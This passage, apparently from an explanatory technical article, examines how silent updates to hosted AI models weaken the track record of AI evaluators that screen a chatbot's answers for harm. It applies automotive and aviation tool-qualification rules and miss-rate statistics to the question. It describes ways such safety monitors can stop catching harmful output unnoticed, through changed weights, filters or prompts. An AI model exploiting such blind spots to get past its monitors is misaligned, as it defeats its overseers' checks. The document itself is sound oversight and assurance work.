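# Silent version updates of hosted AI models and the limits of confidence from use

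## AI evaluators, hosted models and the argument from past use

An AI evaluator is an AI model, together with its instructions and settings, that judges the outputs or behaviour of another AI system. Developers rely on evaluators because a deployed system produces far more text than people can read. Many evaluators are hosted models, which run on a provider's computers and are used over a network. Users never hold the weights, the numbers learned in training that determine how the model responds. The provider can therefore alter or withdraw an evaluator while users still rely on results from before the change. Safety engineers face a similar problem with ordinary software. They sometimes trust a tool because it has performed well in comparable past use, an argument called confidence from use, and must decide how much of that trust remains when the tool changes.

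Suppose a company offers a chatbot and has a hosted model judge whether the chatbot's answers are harmful. Human reviewers have checked the evaluator's verdicts on 3,000 harmful answers and found none that it passed as harmless. The company cites this record in its safety case. *Explicate ’78* (Holloway and Graydon, 2018), a NASA study for the US aviation regulator, gives the usual meaning of "safety case" as a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is safe for a given application in a given operating environment. It defines an assumption in such an argument as a statement that the case relies on but that nobody argues for. The company's case relies on the assumption that the model answering next month's requests is the model that the reviewers checked.

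### The parts of an evaluator

The company's paperwork probably identifies the evaluator only by a model name. At least six parts produced the 3,000 verdicts, and the company controls only some of those parts.

| Part | What it does | Who controls it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Weights | Turn the input into probabilities for the next piece of text | Provider |
| System prompt | Gives the model standing instructions before it sees the answer to judge | User, sometimes with text that the provider adds |
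| Grading instructions | Define "harmful", the form of the verdict and any score threshold | User |
| Sampling settings | Determine how the model picks its words from the probabilities | User, within the provider's limits |
| Filters | Block or flag certain inputs and outputs | Provider or host |
| Serving software and hardware | Route each request and run the weights at some numerical precision | Provider or host |

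Users have only limited control even over the items the table assigns to them. Temperature, the best-known sampling setting, governs how strongly the model favours its most probable next word, and another setting, top_p, rules out improbable words. According to OpenAI's *Changelog*, GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released in September 2026, doesn't accept custom values for either. A company that moves its evaluator to this model therefore leaves both settings to OpenAI. The company still writes its own instructions, but OpenAI's software passes them to the model, and with GPT-6.2 in November OpenAI changed how one of its interfaces handles the field that contains them.

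Filters deserve more attention here than in most applications, because an evaluator of harmful answers routinely sends harmful text to the provider. If the provider tightens a filter, some of those requests may come back blocked, with no verdict. If the company's own code treats a missing verdict as "no harm found", the evaluator starts to miss harmful answers even though its weights have not changed.

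Whether an update helps or hurts a model's judgements can also depend on the prompt around the model. *The Impact of Backbone Evolution on LLM-Based Relevance Assessments* (2026) compares successive versions of several models as judges of search results, under two prompting frameworks. With the UMBRELA framework, Google's Gemini Flash reached its best exact-match score, 48.28%, at version 3.6 and then declined in versions 3.7 and 3.8. With the EXAM framework, it rose from 44.81% at version 2.5 to about 52% and stayed fairly level across the 3.x versions. These are judgements of relevance rather than harm, but for harm too, the company cannot rely on someone else's test of a new version unless that test used the company's own instructions.

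Even an unchanged hosted model returns slightly different probabilities for identical requests, because other users' requests share its batch and successive requests run on different processors, as Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues explain in *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (2025). A careful record separates this noise from version changes. *Can LLM-as-a-Judge Reliably Verify Rubrics in Agentic Scenarios?* (2026), a comparison of models as judges, reports the inference settings for every judge, along with identifiers and access dates for the closed ones, and separately estimates the variation between repeated calls.

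### Snapshots, aliases and endpoints

A snapshot is one fixed set of model weights with its own identifier. An alias is a name that the provider may point to different snapshots over time. OpenAI's chat-latest is an alias. The company moved it to a newer model at least four times between late June and late November 2026, and recommends other models for production use. An older example is deepseek-chat, from the Chinese lab DeepSeek. In *Silent Updates*, Abraham and Bucknall (2026) counted ten documented releases behind that name in nineteen months. A record built up with deepseek-chat over that period would therefore cover several models.

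The form of a model's name does not show whether it is an alias or a fixed snapshot. Anthropic's *Model IDs and versioning* explains that claude-sonnet-4-5 is an alias for the most recent dated snapshot of that version, while the similarly named claude-sonnet-4-6 is itself a snapshot. A safety case that names claude-sonnet-4-5 therefore refers to whichever dated snapshot is most recent. OpenAI's reference page for its model, *GPT-6 Astra*, describes snapshots as a way to lock in a version so that performance and behaviour stay consistent, but it lists only the undated identifier gpt-6-astra.

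An endpoint is one model as offered by one provider or host at one address. (OpenAI uses the word more narrowly, for a route within its interface.) Hosts are companies that serve models developed by others, and the same weights can behave differently from one host to the next. Abraham and Bucknall report that Microsoft's Azure OpenAI service applies a default content filter that is absent from OpenAI's own API (the interface through which other software calls a model). They also found the open model gpt-oss-120b on two hosts, Together AI and Groq. Together AI discloses that it serves the model in MXFP4 format, but Groq does not disclose its precision. If the company moved its evaluator from OpenAI to Azure to simplify billing, it would keep the same model but add a filter that was absent when the reviewers did their work.

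Researchers who test hosted judges face the same limit. *LLM Judges as Raters* (2026), a study of models that score essays, ran every judge through one hosted platform, where the weights and the serving software could not be separated from outside. Its conclusions about version updates therefore apply only to endpoints, which combine the two. During the study, the provider also restricted access to one of the judges, Claude Sonnet 4, for accounts like the researchers' own. The researchers noticed within hours because they kept sending a fixed set of test prompts at temperature 0. A company without such prompts might learn of a milder change much later, or never.

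### How a change breaks the record

The company's record of past use can stop applying to the current system when the provider makes an undisclosed change or announces a replacement, or when somebody changes the system prompt or another component around the weights. These cases overlap, since a provider can change a system prompt without disclosing it.

In their main text, Abraham and Bucknall define a silent update as a change to a deployed AI system that materially affects what users experience and comes without corresponding public disclosure. Their wording for scoring providers is stricter and requires the disclosure to link the change to a specific named version and an effective date. A notice that a provider had "improved its safety filters this autumn" might count as disclosure under the first definition but would fail the second. The stricter definition is more useful to the company,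 which needs a version and a date to work out which of its 3,000 verdicts came from before the change. Here, a silent update therefore means a change that affects a deployed system's behaviour and that nobody has publicly tied to a named version and date.

Such changes can occur at three layers. At the model layer the provider alters the weights, through further training, through distillation (training one model to imitate another) or through quantization (storing the weights at lower precision, which saves memory and money). The system layer takes in what surrounds the weights:

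- system prompts and safety classifiers
- retrieval and access to tools
- the routing of requests and the amount of computation per answer
- the tokenizer, which cuts text into the units that the model reads.

The surface layer concerns the product through which people use the model. Abraham and Bucknall include here any difference between a provider's chatbot and its API, and the substitution of one model for another mid-session. The first would matter to the company if its reviewers had tried the evaluator in a chat window and its engineers had then connected it through the API.

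Version pinning, which means requesting a snapshot by its identifier instead of an alias, fixes only the model layer at best. Anthropic commits to keeping the weights fixed for each identifier, but warns that the request router, safety classifiers and sampling logic can change. It says these updates occasionally produce minor differences in behaviour and are the most likely cause when a stable identifier starts to behave unexpectedly. Users also have to take the fixed weights on trust, because none of the nine providers that Abraham and Bucknall examined publishes enough for an outsider to confirm which version is responding.

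An announced replacement is easier to notice than a silent one. On 11 June 2026, OpenAI gave notice that it would shut down gpt-5-2025-08-07, a dated snapshot, on 11 December. It recommends gpt-6.1-sol instead. A company that had pinned that snapshot would have a record that was sound up to a known date, but after that date the record would describe a model that nobody could call through the standard API. The company would have no record for the successor. Providers can also retire the tools around a model. OpenAI set 30 November 2026 as the end date for the stored prompts that users kept on its servers and for its hosted Evals platform, including the graders.

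The components around a model can change while its weights stay the same. Chauvin and colleagues mention three incidents in 2025 in which users of the social network X received a version of the chatbot Grok with a modified system prompt. Two were blamed on rogue employees and the third on a bad update. The company can cause the same problem in its own evaluator. If an employee rewrites the definition of "harmful" in the grading instructions, perhaps to reduce false alarms, the 3,000 verdicts were made under the old definition.

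An evaluator's past record can become outdated even when the change to the model is an improvement. On 25 September 2026 OpenAI fixed a bug in image encoding that had degraded how GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna understood images, but kept the models' names the same. The update was not silent, because OpenAI announced it and advised anyone who works with image inputs to rerun their evaluations. The fix would have mattered little for an evaluator that reads only text. For one that judges answers containing pictures, the earlier record describes the model with the bug.

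### Why engineers qualify tools

Tool qualification means showing that engineers can rely on a software tool for a stated use in safety-related work. It is needed because a compiler, which translates source code into a running program, can introduce an error into a product whose source code was correct. A testing tool can also miss an error that is already there, and engineers then ship the product believing it is sound. Wildmoser, Philipps and Slotosch give these two dangers as the reason ISO 26262, the safety standard for road vehicles, requires manufacturers to evaluate their software tools. NASA's *SWE-136*, its guidance on accrediting tools, starts from the premise that all software development tools contain some defects.

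The company's evaluator belongs with the testing tools as long as it only reports. The harm a miss can do depends on how the company uses the reports. Holloway and Graydon explain that DO-178C, the guidance for airborne software, treats a tool that might fail to detect an error as a separate case when engineers use its output to justify dropping other checks. This would apply if the company cited the clean record as a reason to stop human review. If the company used the verdicts to choose training examples for the chatbot, the evaluator would be more like a compiler, because a miss would feed harmful answers back into the product.

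NASA accredits a tool for a specific purpose and asks project managers to check whether the accreditation is current and applies to their task. It also warns about tools that have each passed separately but have never been used together. An evaluator is such a combination, and putting a new filter in front of a familiar model creates a new one. NASA accepts validation through use for tools that touch the product only indirectly, such as a database of software defects. The company wants to rely on use in the same way to validate a tool that its safety argument depends on. This is understandable, because it cannot inspect the weights or how the provider developed them, so observed performance is most of the evidence it can get.

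### When two evaluators are the same tool

An evaluator that has the same name as yesterday's is plainly not always the same tool, as deepseek-chat shows. Having the same weights is a better criterion, but it leaves out the prompt, the filters and the serving software. Requiring every component to be identical is probably too strict, since even replacing a worn processor would count as a change, and the company has no means of checking that the requirement is met.

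Chauvin and colleagues instead judge whether a model has changed by its behaviour, using a definition from earlier work on auditing hosted models. Let P be the distribution of responses from one API, and Q the distribution from another, or from the same API at a later date. The two are equivalent if and only if P = Q for every prompt, whatever the cause of any difference. This definition is exact, but it counts new phrasing in the evaluator's explanations as a change even if no verdict is affected. The company needs to know only that the evaluator still catches the kinds of harmful answer its chatbot will produce. That is not necessarily easier to test, because an update could leave nearly every response unchanged but make the evaluator miss a single type of harm, and a general comparison might well overlook this.

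Some replacements have large effects. *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift* (2026) reports what happened when Mistral-Small 3.1 was replaced with the adjacent version, 3.2, as the judge scoring a set of proposals, of which the top 30% were to go forward. The prompts and score threshold stayed the same, but 59% of the top-scoring set changed, and the new judge gave 93% of the proposals the same score. This shows that an evaluator can lose most of its ability to distinguish cases while the software around it keeps collecting scores as usual. The result comes from one swap between two versions of one model, and it doesn't show how a swap would affect harmful-or-harmless verdicts, which involve no ranking.

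## What safety standards require before past use counts

The safety standards for cars, aircraft and industrial plant are the best place to look for rules on past use, though chatbot makers don't have to follow them. Engineers in these industries have long had to defend arguments based on past use to assessors. ISO 26262, the standard for cars, is unusually explicit about tools. Its eighth part, *Road vehicles — Functional safety — Part 8*, covers change management, the reuse of proven components and confidence in software tools, which is the subject of clause 11 in the 2018 edition. ISO sells the text, so most outsiders know the clause from guides by engineers, trade associations and tool makers.

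### How much confidence a tool needs

Engineers start with a plan that names the tool, its configuration, its use case and the environment it will run in, according to *The Qualification of Software Tools in Safety-Related Development* (Bagnara, 2021). They also record the highest automotive safety integrity level (ASIL) of the software they will develop with the tool. ASILs run from A to D, and D has the strictest requirements.

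The engineers then rate the tool on two scales. Tool impact (TI) is TI1 if a malfunction could neither introduce an error into the product nor leave one undetected, and TI2 in every other case. Tool error detection (TD) expresses how likely it is that something in the process will prevent or catch the malfunction. TD1 stands for high confidence, TD2 for medium, and TD3 for low or unknown. Together the two ratings give the tool confidence level (TCL):

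| | TD1 | TD2 | TD3 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| TI1 | TCL1 | TCL1 | TCL1 |
| TI2 | TCL1 | TCL2 | TCL3 |

The name "tool confidence level" (TCL) is misleading because it refers to how much confidence engineers need to have in the tool, not how much they already have. Engineers must qualify a tool at TCL2 or TCL3, but not at TCL1.

ZVEI's *Software for Safety-Related Automotive Systems* (2020), a guideline from the German electrical manufacturers' association, gives examples. A static analyser, which searches source code for errors without running it, gets TI2 because it can miss an error. If no other test looks for that class of error, the analyser also gets TD3, which results in TCL3. A code generator also gets TI2, because it can introduce errors. But if engineers verify all of its output with tests, reviews and static analysis, they can rate it TD1, and it needs no qualification.

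The company's evaluator can miss a harmful answer, so it gets TI2. Its TD rating depends on what happens to the answers it passes. If people read all of them, they would probably catch most of the misses, and the company could argue for TD1. If nobody reads them, the rating is TD3 and the evaluator needs the highest level of confidence. So if the company stops human review because of 3,000 clean verdicts, those verdicts have to meet a higher standard.

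Adding checks often takes less work than qualifying a tool. In *ISO 26262*, Slotosch, Wildmoser and colleagues analysed an industrial chain of 37 tools with 136 use cases. Initially, 11 of the tools needed qualification. Adding checks, mostly easy ones such as inspecting a log file, brought 10 of the 11 down to TCL1, the level that requires no qualification. They also recommend running a second, independently developed tool for the same purpose, but warn that two tools with a common component can fail together.

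The company could use a second hosted model as a cross-check, but two models from one provider may share training data, filters and serving software, so a single update could affect both. ZVEI also points out that removing a redundant tool may invalidate the argument for a low TCL. If the provider retired the second model, the company would have to classify its evaluator again, even though the evaluator had not changed.

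### The four qualification methods

For tools at TCL2 and TCL3, ISO 26262 offers four methods of qualification and rates each one by ASIL. TASKING, a maker of compilers for embedded software, gives the ratings as follows:

| Method | ASIL A or B | ASIL C, TCL2 | ASIL C, TCL3 | ASIL D |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Increased confidence from use | Highly recommended | Highly recommended | Recommended | Recommended |
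| Evaluation of the tool's development process | Highly recommended | Highly recommended | Recommended | Recommended |
| Validation of the tool | Recommended | Recommended | Highly recommended | Highly recommended |
| Development to a safety standard | Recommended | Recommended | Highly recommended | Highly recommended |

The table includes past use at every level, ranking it above testing where the stakes are lower and below testing where they are highest. A chatbot has no ASIL, so the company would have to judge for itself which column fits. An evaluator that checks for explosives recipes surely belongs in a higher-stakes column than one that checks for rudeness.

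Two of the methods depend on how the provider develops the model, which the company can't inspect or control, so only validation and past use remain. The *Tool Management Guideline* from Eclipse S-CORE, an open-source project for vehicle software, makes validation the basis of all tool qualification, even for ordinary tools.

The company might prefer to present its 3,000 verdicts as validation, since people checked each one. That would earn a higher rating at ASIL D, but version changes would still be a problem. Bagnara explains that validation must use the user's own environment and the exact production configuration. His example is a tool that checks C programs. The 1999 version of C leaves 112 behaviours for each compiler to define, which allows more than 2<sup>112</sup> dialects. Changing one compiler option may cause the checker to analyse the wrong code. Grading instructions, sampling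 settings and the filters that the provider controls are similar options.

Bagnara sharply criticizes vendors who advertise "certified tools". Engineers can qualify a tool only in the context of its actual use, and the user is ultimately responsible. A model provider's certificates and benchmark scores might save the company some work, but the company would still have to qualify the model for its own use.

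### The conditions for confidence from use

Clause 11.4.7 allows engineers to argue from past use only under certain conditions:

- They have used the tool before for the same purpose and in comparable use cases.
- They have sufficient and adequate data.
- They have recorded the tool's malfunctions and wrong outputs systematically.
- They state the version and configuration to which the experience applies.
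- They treat the argument as valid only for the version they considered.

The requirement that past use had a comparable purpose excludes most of what people know about a popular model. A provider may have hundreds of millions of users, but few of them use the model to judge whether another system's answers are harmful. Even the company's own record may be too broad. If most of the 3,000 answers in it contained insults and the chatbot now gives medical advice, the two uses are hardly comparable.

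The clause sets no minimum number of cases, so the number of failure-free verdicts needed has to be worked out statistically. Systematic recording means that somebody looked for malfunctions and wrote down what they found, even in cases that turned out well. For an evaluator, malfunctions include missed harms, blocked requests and garbled verdicts.

The last condition is the hardest for hosted models to meet. It applies even to small changes and improvements, so the company cannot carry the old snapshot's record of use over to a new snapshot.

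Engineers do not always argue this carefully. EL-Sayed's presentation *IEC 61508* (2024), on the general standard for industrial safety systems, includes a sample entry that justifies a compiler by confidence from use. The only grounds given are that the industry regards the compiler highly and that the developers have used it successfully on many projects. The entry doesn't include a version number or a failure count. A company could write the same justification for almost any leading AI model, but it would show very little about the verdicts that model will give next month.

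### AI tools in the automotive standards

ISO's separate guidance on AI in cars, *Road vehicles — Safety and artificial intelligence* (ISO/PAS 8800, 2024), doesn't fill the gap. It applies to AI systems inside production vehicles, and its scope statement expressly excludes specific guidelines for software tools that use AI methods. Clause 15 does cover tools, but ISO's contents list shows that it concerns the frameworks and tools developers use to build AI models. That might include an evaluator that selects training examples, but not one that only reports on a finished chatbot.

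Validas, a firm that sells tool qualification, says on its page *ISO/PAS 8800* that the principles of clause 11 apply directly within the 2024 document. The firm has an interest in that reading, but the reading seems sensible. If it is right, an AI evaluator has to meet the same conditions as a compiler. ISO already lists that document as due for revision.

UL Solutions' *What to Expect with Version 3 of ISO 26262* (2024) described plans to adapt Part 6, which covers software in the vehicle, to machine learning. *Evolution of Functional Safety* (2025), from the consultancy HORIBA MIRA, gave the end of 2027 as the likely publication date for the new edition. In its *Automotive Standards Update* (2026), Omnex expects a second draft in the last quarter of 2026 and publication in the second quarter of 2028. Omnex also wants the committees to close gaps in the standard, including the validation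 of machine learning and drift in neural networks. These topics concern AI that runs in the car. Until the new edition appears, the 2018 rules for tools still apply.

### Service history in aviation

Aviation engineers call this kind of evidence service history. DO-178B, the 1992 predecessor of DO-178C, defines it as a continuous period in which software operates in a known environment while somebody records its successive failures. The period has to be continuous so that applicants can't leave out the weeks in which the software failed or sat idle. Ferrell and Ferrell's *Software Service History Handbook* (2002), a study for the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), lists six matters on which the acceptability of the argument depends under DO-178B:

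- configuration management of the software
- effectiveness of problem reporting
- stability and maturity of the software
- relevance of the environment in which the history arose
- actual error rates
- impact of modifications.

Few applicants had used the method by 2002, because they found it hard to show that a history was relevant and sufficient. The handbook is research, not FAA policy, but the problems it describes closely match those of hosted models.

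When a vendor issues a patch, for example, some customers install it and others don't, so the total hours of use belong to several different programs. Ferrell and Ferrell conclude that engineers have to divide such a history by version and count only the versions that clearly resemble the one they intend to use. The ten releases that Abraham and Bucknall counted behind deepseek-chat would need the same treatment. Hosted models add a difficulty that the handbook didn't have to consider, because their customers may not know which version is running, whereas a customer who declines a patch does.

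Error reports are another weak point. Users who find a way around a problem stop reporting it. Vendors may log faults they find themselves differently from those customers report, and may fix a minor fault that annoys many people before a dangerous one that affects few. Safety evaluation is a small and unusual use of a general-purpose model. If an update made the model slightly worse at recognising veiled threats, few users might complain, and the provider could have good commercial reasons to work on something else.

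The handbook also discusses how to measure the length of a history. Flight hours would be a poor measure for software that runs only during landing, so it may make more sense to count landings. For the same reason, the company was right to count harmful answers rather than days of service. An evaluator could run for a year on a well-behaved chatbot and hardly ever face the cases that matter. Ferrell and Ferrell note that error-handling code is among the parts least likely to have run during the recorded period, and rare kinds of harm are similarly unlikely to have come up.

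DO-178B has no rule on whether the count should start again when a program changes substantially. Some statistical models of software reliability reset the clock after a major change, because the program that engineers tracked is no longer the one in use, while others adjust for the change. The handbook's worksheets include the question of whether there are enough data since the last safety-related fix to show that it worked and that no new safety problem has appeared. The company could not answer this for a silent update, because it would not know when the period after the fix began.

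Service history has a more limited role in DO-330, the newer aviation guidance on tools. DO-330 has five tool qualification levels, from TQL-1 (the strictest) to TQL-5. A tool that only verifies one product of the development process needs TQL-5. If engineers also use its results to drop other checks, and the software belongs to one of the two most critical classes, the tool needs TQL-4. Pothon (2013), in *DO-330/ED-215*, describes how engineers could use section 11.4 to move a tool from TQL-5 to TQL-4. They first qualify the tool at TQL-5 and record how it performs in operation. If the record shows that certain other verification activities never find an error, they can propose to drop those activities and use the service history to support TQL-4.

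This is close to what the company wants to do with its human reviewers, but in Pothon's scheme the history supplements an existing qualification. TQL-5 looks attainable for a hosted model because it requires no data from the tool's developer. However, it does require users to identify and archive the items in the tool's configuration, and to analyse how known problems affect the intended use. The company can archive its instructions, settings and every verdict, but it has no way to archive the model.

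### An unchanged program in changed conditions

Even a perfectly stable tool can outlive its record. Ferrell and Ferrell illustrate this with two well-known failures.

Ariane 5 reused software from the earlier Ariane 4 rocket, including a function that aligned the inertial platform, the unit that senses the rocket's motion. The function stayed active for 50 seconds because of a launch sequence that was no longer in use. On flight 501, in 1996, it produced a software exception, a signal that the program cannot process a condition normally. The backup processor shut down, and errors followed in the primary one. The rocket's angle of attack exceeded 20 degrees, a booster separated and the rocket destroyed itself. Engineers could have found the fault by comparing the two rockets' flight conditions and the ranges of values the software would have to handle.

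The Patriot air defence system failed to intercept a Scud missile at Dhahran in Saudi Arabia in 1991. Its designers built it to defend against aircraft during fairly short attacks and expected it to run for hours at a time. In the Gulf War, crews ran it for days to defend against missiles. Its clock drifted, uncorrected, until the system could no longer do its job. According to the handbook, the software met its specification, and the drift became a fault only when people redefined the system's task. Ferrell and Ferrell think this problem would have been harder to foresee than the one in Ariane 5.

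The company would face the same risk even if it could freeze its evaluator, because the chatbot would keep changing. A new version of the chatbot might write longer answers or answer in more languages, and users might find new ways to get harmful text out of it. Reviewers who checked verdicts on single answers learned little about how well the evaluator judges a conversation of two hundred turns. Version pinning therefore addresses only one of the two ways a record can lose its relevance.

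### What engineers must renew after a change

Under Clause 11.4.7, past use stops counting whenever something changes, but other parts of the standards are less strict. If the standards always made engineers start from nothing after a change, few companies could afford to update a tool, and the rules would be a poor model for AI evaluators, whose providers release new versions every few months.

Section 11.2 of DO-330, as Pothon describes it, has separate rules for three situations:

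| Situation | What engineers must do |
| --- | --- |
| Tool unchanged | Confirm that the version, requirements, data and environment are the same and that the new project needs no higher qualification level |
| Operational environment changed | Show that the environment in which the developer tested the tool still represents the one in which it runs, and analyse the user's own verification and validation |
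| Tool changed | Analyse the impact of the change and repeat the verification that it affects |

Pothon considers the rule for a changed environment the most important of these. For an installed tool, this change is the easiest to deal with, because a user who upgrades a workstation can assess the effect without going back to the tool's developer. With a hosted model, it is one of the hardest changes to notice, because the provider upgrades the machines and the user may not hear about it.

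IEC 61508 has its own version rule for "offline" tools, which support development and cannot directly influence the safety system while it runs. A hosted evaluator that grades a chatbot before release is offline in this sense, even though it is used over the internet, but one that blocks answers during live conversations is not. The pre-release evaluator would belong to T2, one of the three classes of offline tool that EL-Sayed summarises. T2 covers tools that support testing or verification and can fail to reveal defects.

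Engineers must qualify each new version of an offline tool, but they may rely on evidence from an earlier version. Conrad, Munier and Rauch call this "delta qualification" in *Qualifying Software Tools According to ISO 26262*. The planned third edition of IEC 61508 would still count past use as evidence. In the draft scheme that EL-Sayed presents, evidence from a tool's usage history is highly recommended at the second of four confidence levels and recommended at the others. Configuration management by the user is highly recommended at all levels above the lowest.

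Assessors apply a similar approach to software that a manufacturer wants to reuse inside a product. CASS (2023), a guide for assessments under IEC 61508, lets engineers establish an earlier release as a baseline from its operating history and defect records, then assess the differences between that release and the present one. They may also pool the histories of several releases, but only with a quantitative justification for treating the releases as one. The guide covers reused components, but its reasoning also applies to tools. The company could pool verdicts from two snapshots if it had measured how far their judgements agree, but not merely because the provider gave them the same name.

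The standards therefore do not require a full restart, but impact analysis and delta qualification both begin with a description of the change. If a provider announces that it tightened its filter for weapons content on 3 March, the company can retest the evaluator on answers about weapons and keep most of its other evidence. Without an announcement, the company doesn't know there is a change to analyse.

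Even a candid announcement may not be enough when the weights change. The developers of an ordinary program can list the files they altered and trace which functions depend on them. Retraining can alter weights throughout a neural network, and neither the provider nor the user can work out from the weights which judgements will change. To find out, they have to run the old and new versions on the same cases and compare the results. Partial renewal still saves effort because the old test cases and human labels remain usable, but the company still has to make the comparison.

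### The conditions applied to a hosted evaluator

The conditions in clause 11.4.7 and in DO-178B overlap, so the company can work through them together. In the last column, we assume the company keeps careful records and pins a snapshot where the provider offers one.

| Condition | The company's evaluator | Can a hosted evaluator meet it? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Same purpose and comparable use cases | The company knows what it asked the evaluator to judge and can compare old answers with new ones | Yes |
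| Adequate data and known error rates | Reviewers checked 3,000 verdicts on harmful answers, and the company can sort them by date and model identifier | Yes, if one version produced enough of them |
| Systematic recording of malfunctions | The company can log missed harms, blocked requests and garbled verdicts, but does not see other users' reports | Partly |
| Stated version and configuration | The company can record the identifier, its instructions and its settings, but not the provider's filters, routing or hardware | Partly |
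| Relevant operating environment | The provider can change the serving software and hardware without notice | Only for the parts that the company runs |
| Stability and maturity | The provider decides how often the service changes and when the snapshot retires | No, not by the company's own efforts |
| Analysis of the impact of modifications | The company can analyse announced changes and test for some others | Partly |
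| Validity only for the version considered | The company can limit its claim to one identifier but cannot confirm that the same system is behind it | Not verifiably |

More data would help with only some of these rows. If the reviewers checked 30,000 verdicts instead of 3,000, the company would know the evaluator's past error rate much more precisely, but it would learn nothing more about which system had produced the verdicts or whether that system was still running.

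The company's record still supports a narrower claim, that between two stated dates, under a stated identifier and with archived instructions, the evaluator passed none of 3,000 harmful answers as harmless. To rely on the evaluator next month, the company also needs evidence that nothing relevant has changed since then. Engineers can get much of that evidence for an installed compiler by comparing the program file with an archived copy, but users of a hosted model have no file to compare.

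## How much a track record proves, and what a change takes away

An evaluator that passed none of 3,000 harmful answers as harmless may still miss some. If it missed one in 5,000, the reviewers would more likely than not have found no misses. The company therefore needs to know how high the miss rate (the share of harmful answers that the evaluator passes) could be without the checks revealing it. A simple formula gives this rate for a system that stays the same, but the result is much weaker if the provider changes the model partway through the record.

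### The bound for a clean record

Let p be the miss rate and n the number of harmful answers checked. If the checks are independent, the probability that none of them shows a miss is (1 − p)<sup>n</sup>. For 3,000 checks, this is about 55% at a miss rate of 0.02%, 5% at 0.1%, and practically zero at 1%. By convention, the 95% upper bound is the rate at which the probability falls to 5%:

(1 − p)<sup>n</sup> = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05<sup>1/n</sup>

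The natural logarithm of 0.05 is close to −3, and for small p the logarithm of 1 − p is close to −p, so the bound is about 3/n.

| Checks without a miss | 95% upper bound on the miss rate |
| --- | --- |
| 100 | 3.0% |
| 300 | 1.0% |
| 600 | 0.5% |
| 2,400 | 0.12% |
| 3,000 | 0.10% |

*On Reliability Assessment When a Software-based System Is Replaced* (Littlewood, Salako and colleagues, 2020) uses the same formula at 99% confidence. At that level, the company's bound would rise to about 0.15%.

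Salako and Zhao (2022) explain in *The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests in Bayesian Software Reliability Assessments* that the "95%" here means software with a failure rate worse than the bound has at most a 5% chance of passing all the tests. It does not mean there is a 95% probability that the rate is below the bound. To calculate that probability, the company has to state what it believed about the miss rate before the checks. If it considered every miss rate from 0 to 100% equally likely, the two figures would be almost the same.

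A record of this size cannot support a claim of at most one miss in a million. By the same formula, the company would need about three million clean checks for that.

### A change partway through the record

Suppose the company learns that the provider switched the model after check 2,400. Only the last 600 checks tested the current version, so the bound rises from 0.1% to 0.5%. The new version may well be better than the old one, but the company has less evidence about it. If the 3,000 checks had been split equally among ten releases, as could happen behind an alias like deepseek-chat, the current release would have 300 checks and a bound of 1%.

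Now suppose the new version is worse. The reviewers find no misses in the first 2,400 checks and 12 in the last 600. If the company pools all the checks, it averages the current version with one that is no longer running, and gets a miss rate of 12 in 3,000, or 0.4%, with a 95% upper bound of about 0.65%. But the current version missed 12 in 600, or 2%, with an upper bound of about 3.2%. Even its 95% lower bound, about 1.2%, is well above the pooled upper bound.

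A company that dates its verdicts would probably notice if all 12 misses fell in the last fifth of the record. If the miss rate had been constant, the chance of that would be 0.2<sup>12</sup>, or about one in 240 million. With two misses the chance is 4%, and with one it is 20%, so the company can detect only fairly large changes from the dates. If the reviewers find no misses, nothing in the record indicates whether or when the model changed.

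The bound then depends on how precisely the company can date the change. If it knows only that the change came between checks 1,200 and 2,900, it can safely count only the last 100 checks, which give a bound of 3%. If it can't rule out a change after the last check, it can't be sure that any of the checks tested the current version, so the record alone gives no bound on the miss rate.

The company could try averaging over the possible dates of a change. Suppose there was exactly one change, equally likely to fall after any of the checks, and the old version missed nothing. The probability that a new version with miss rate p would leave the whole record clean is then about 1/(3,000p), which falls to 5% at a miss rate of 0.67%, almost seven times the original bound. This result should not reassure the company, because it depends on a guess about when the provider makes changes, and the company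 should be worried about a change as recent as last week.

### What the formula assumes

The bound holds only if one fixed system produced all the verdicts, the answers checked represent those the evaluator will face, the checks are independent, and the reviewers noticed every miss. Similar conditions apply to what engineers call "proven in use" arguments, which rely on operating history. *Basic requirements for proven-in-use arguments* (Schäbe and Braband, 2015) derives those conditions from a model of how software fails.

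In their model, the faults in a program are fixed, and failures look random because the inputs that trigger them arrive at random. If each fault is rarely triggered, the faults act independently and conditions stay constant, the failures approach a Poisson process, in which they occur at a steady average rate. Chance inside the software can be handled in the same way, so an evaluator whose wording varies from call to call is not a problem in itself. A change to the software is a problem, because the rate is no longer steady. Schäbe and Braband conclude that an argument from past use needs the following:

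- The environment affects the component at random and is typical of the intended use.
- The components whose records engineers combine are similar. After a bug fix, engineers usually have to treat the component as a different one.
- People can observe all failures, and they record them.
- People record all periods of use, including when a unit was out of service.

Requests that get no verdict should not count toward the evaluator's track record, just as time out of service does not count toward a machine's. If the provider's filter blocked 500 of the 3,000 requests and the company's code logged them as "harmful", the evaluator judged only 2,500 answers.

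Schäbe and Braband's example of the Therac-25, a radiation therapy machine, shows how a typical environment can stop being typical. The machine gave patients massive overdoses in at least six incidents between 1985 and 1987. One fault, present from the start, took effect only when an operator entered an unusual sequence of keystrokes within eight seconds, and operators needed practice before they could type that fast. By Schäbe and Braband's rough estimate, the machines had run for about 50,000 hours without failure by the day before the first incident. Even the lowest safety level in IEC 61508 requires 300,000 hours. The way people use a chatbot can also change as they gain practice.

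The requirement to observe all failures is hard to meet because the company counts an answer as harmful only if a reviewer recognises the harm. If both the reviewer and the evaluator overlook a coded threat, the answer never enters the set of 3,000. If reviewers overlook half of the harmful answers that the evaluator misses, the true bound is about 0.2%, not 0.1%.

### Checks that resemble each other

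Suppose the company's testers produced the 3,000 harmful answers from 150 basic prompts, with 20 small variations of each. If the evaluator always treats the variations of a prompt alike, the company has 150 independent checks, and the bound is 2%.

*Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (Salako and Zhao, 2022) reviews why failures cluster in ordinary software. Inputs that cause failure often lie close together in a region of the input space, and a system that receives one may then receive several more. For an evaluator, such a region might be a language, a style of role play or a type of euphemism.

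In *The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests*, Salako and Zhao use a model in which the result of each test can depend on the one before. Its second parameter, λ, is the probability that a failure follows a failure. The probability of n tests without a failure is then

(1 − p) × (1 − (1 − λ)p/(1 − p))<sup>n−1</sup>

If λ equals p, the tests are independent and the formula reduces to (1 − p)<sup>n</sup>. For the company's 3,000 clean checks, the model gives these bounds:

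| Probability that a miss follows a miss | 95% upper bound on the miss rate |
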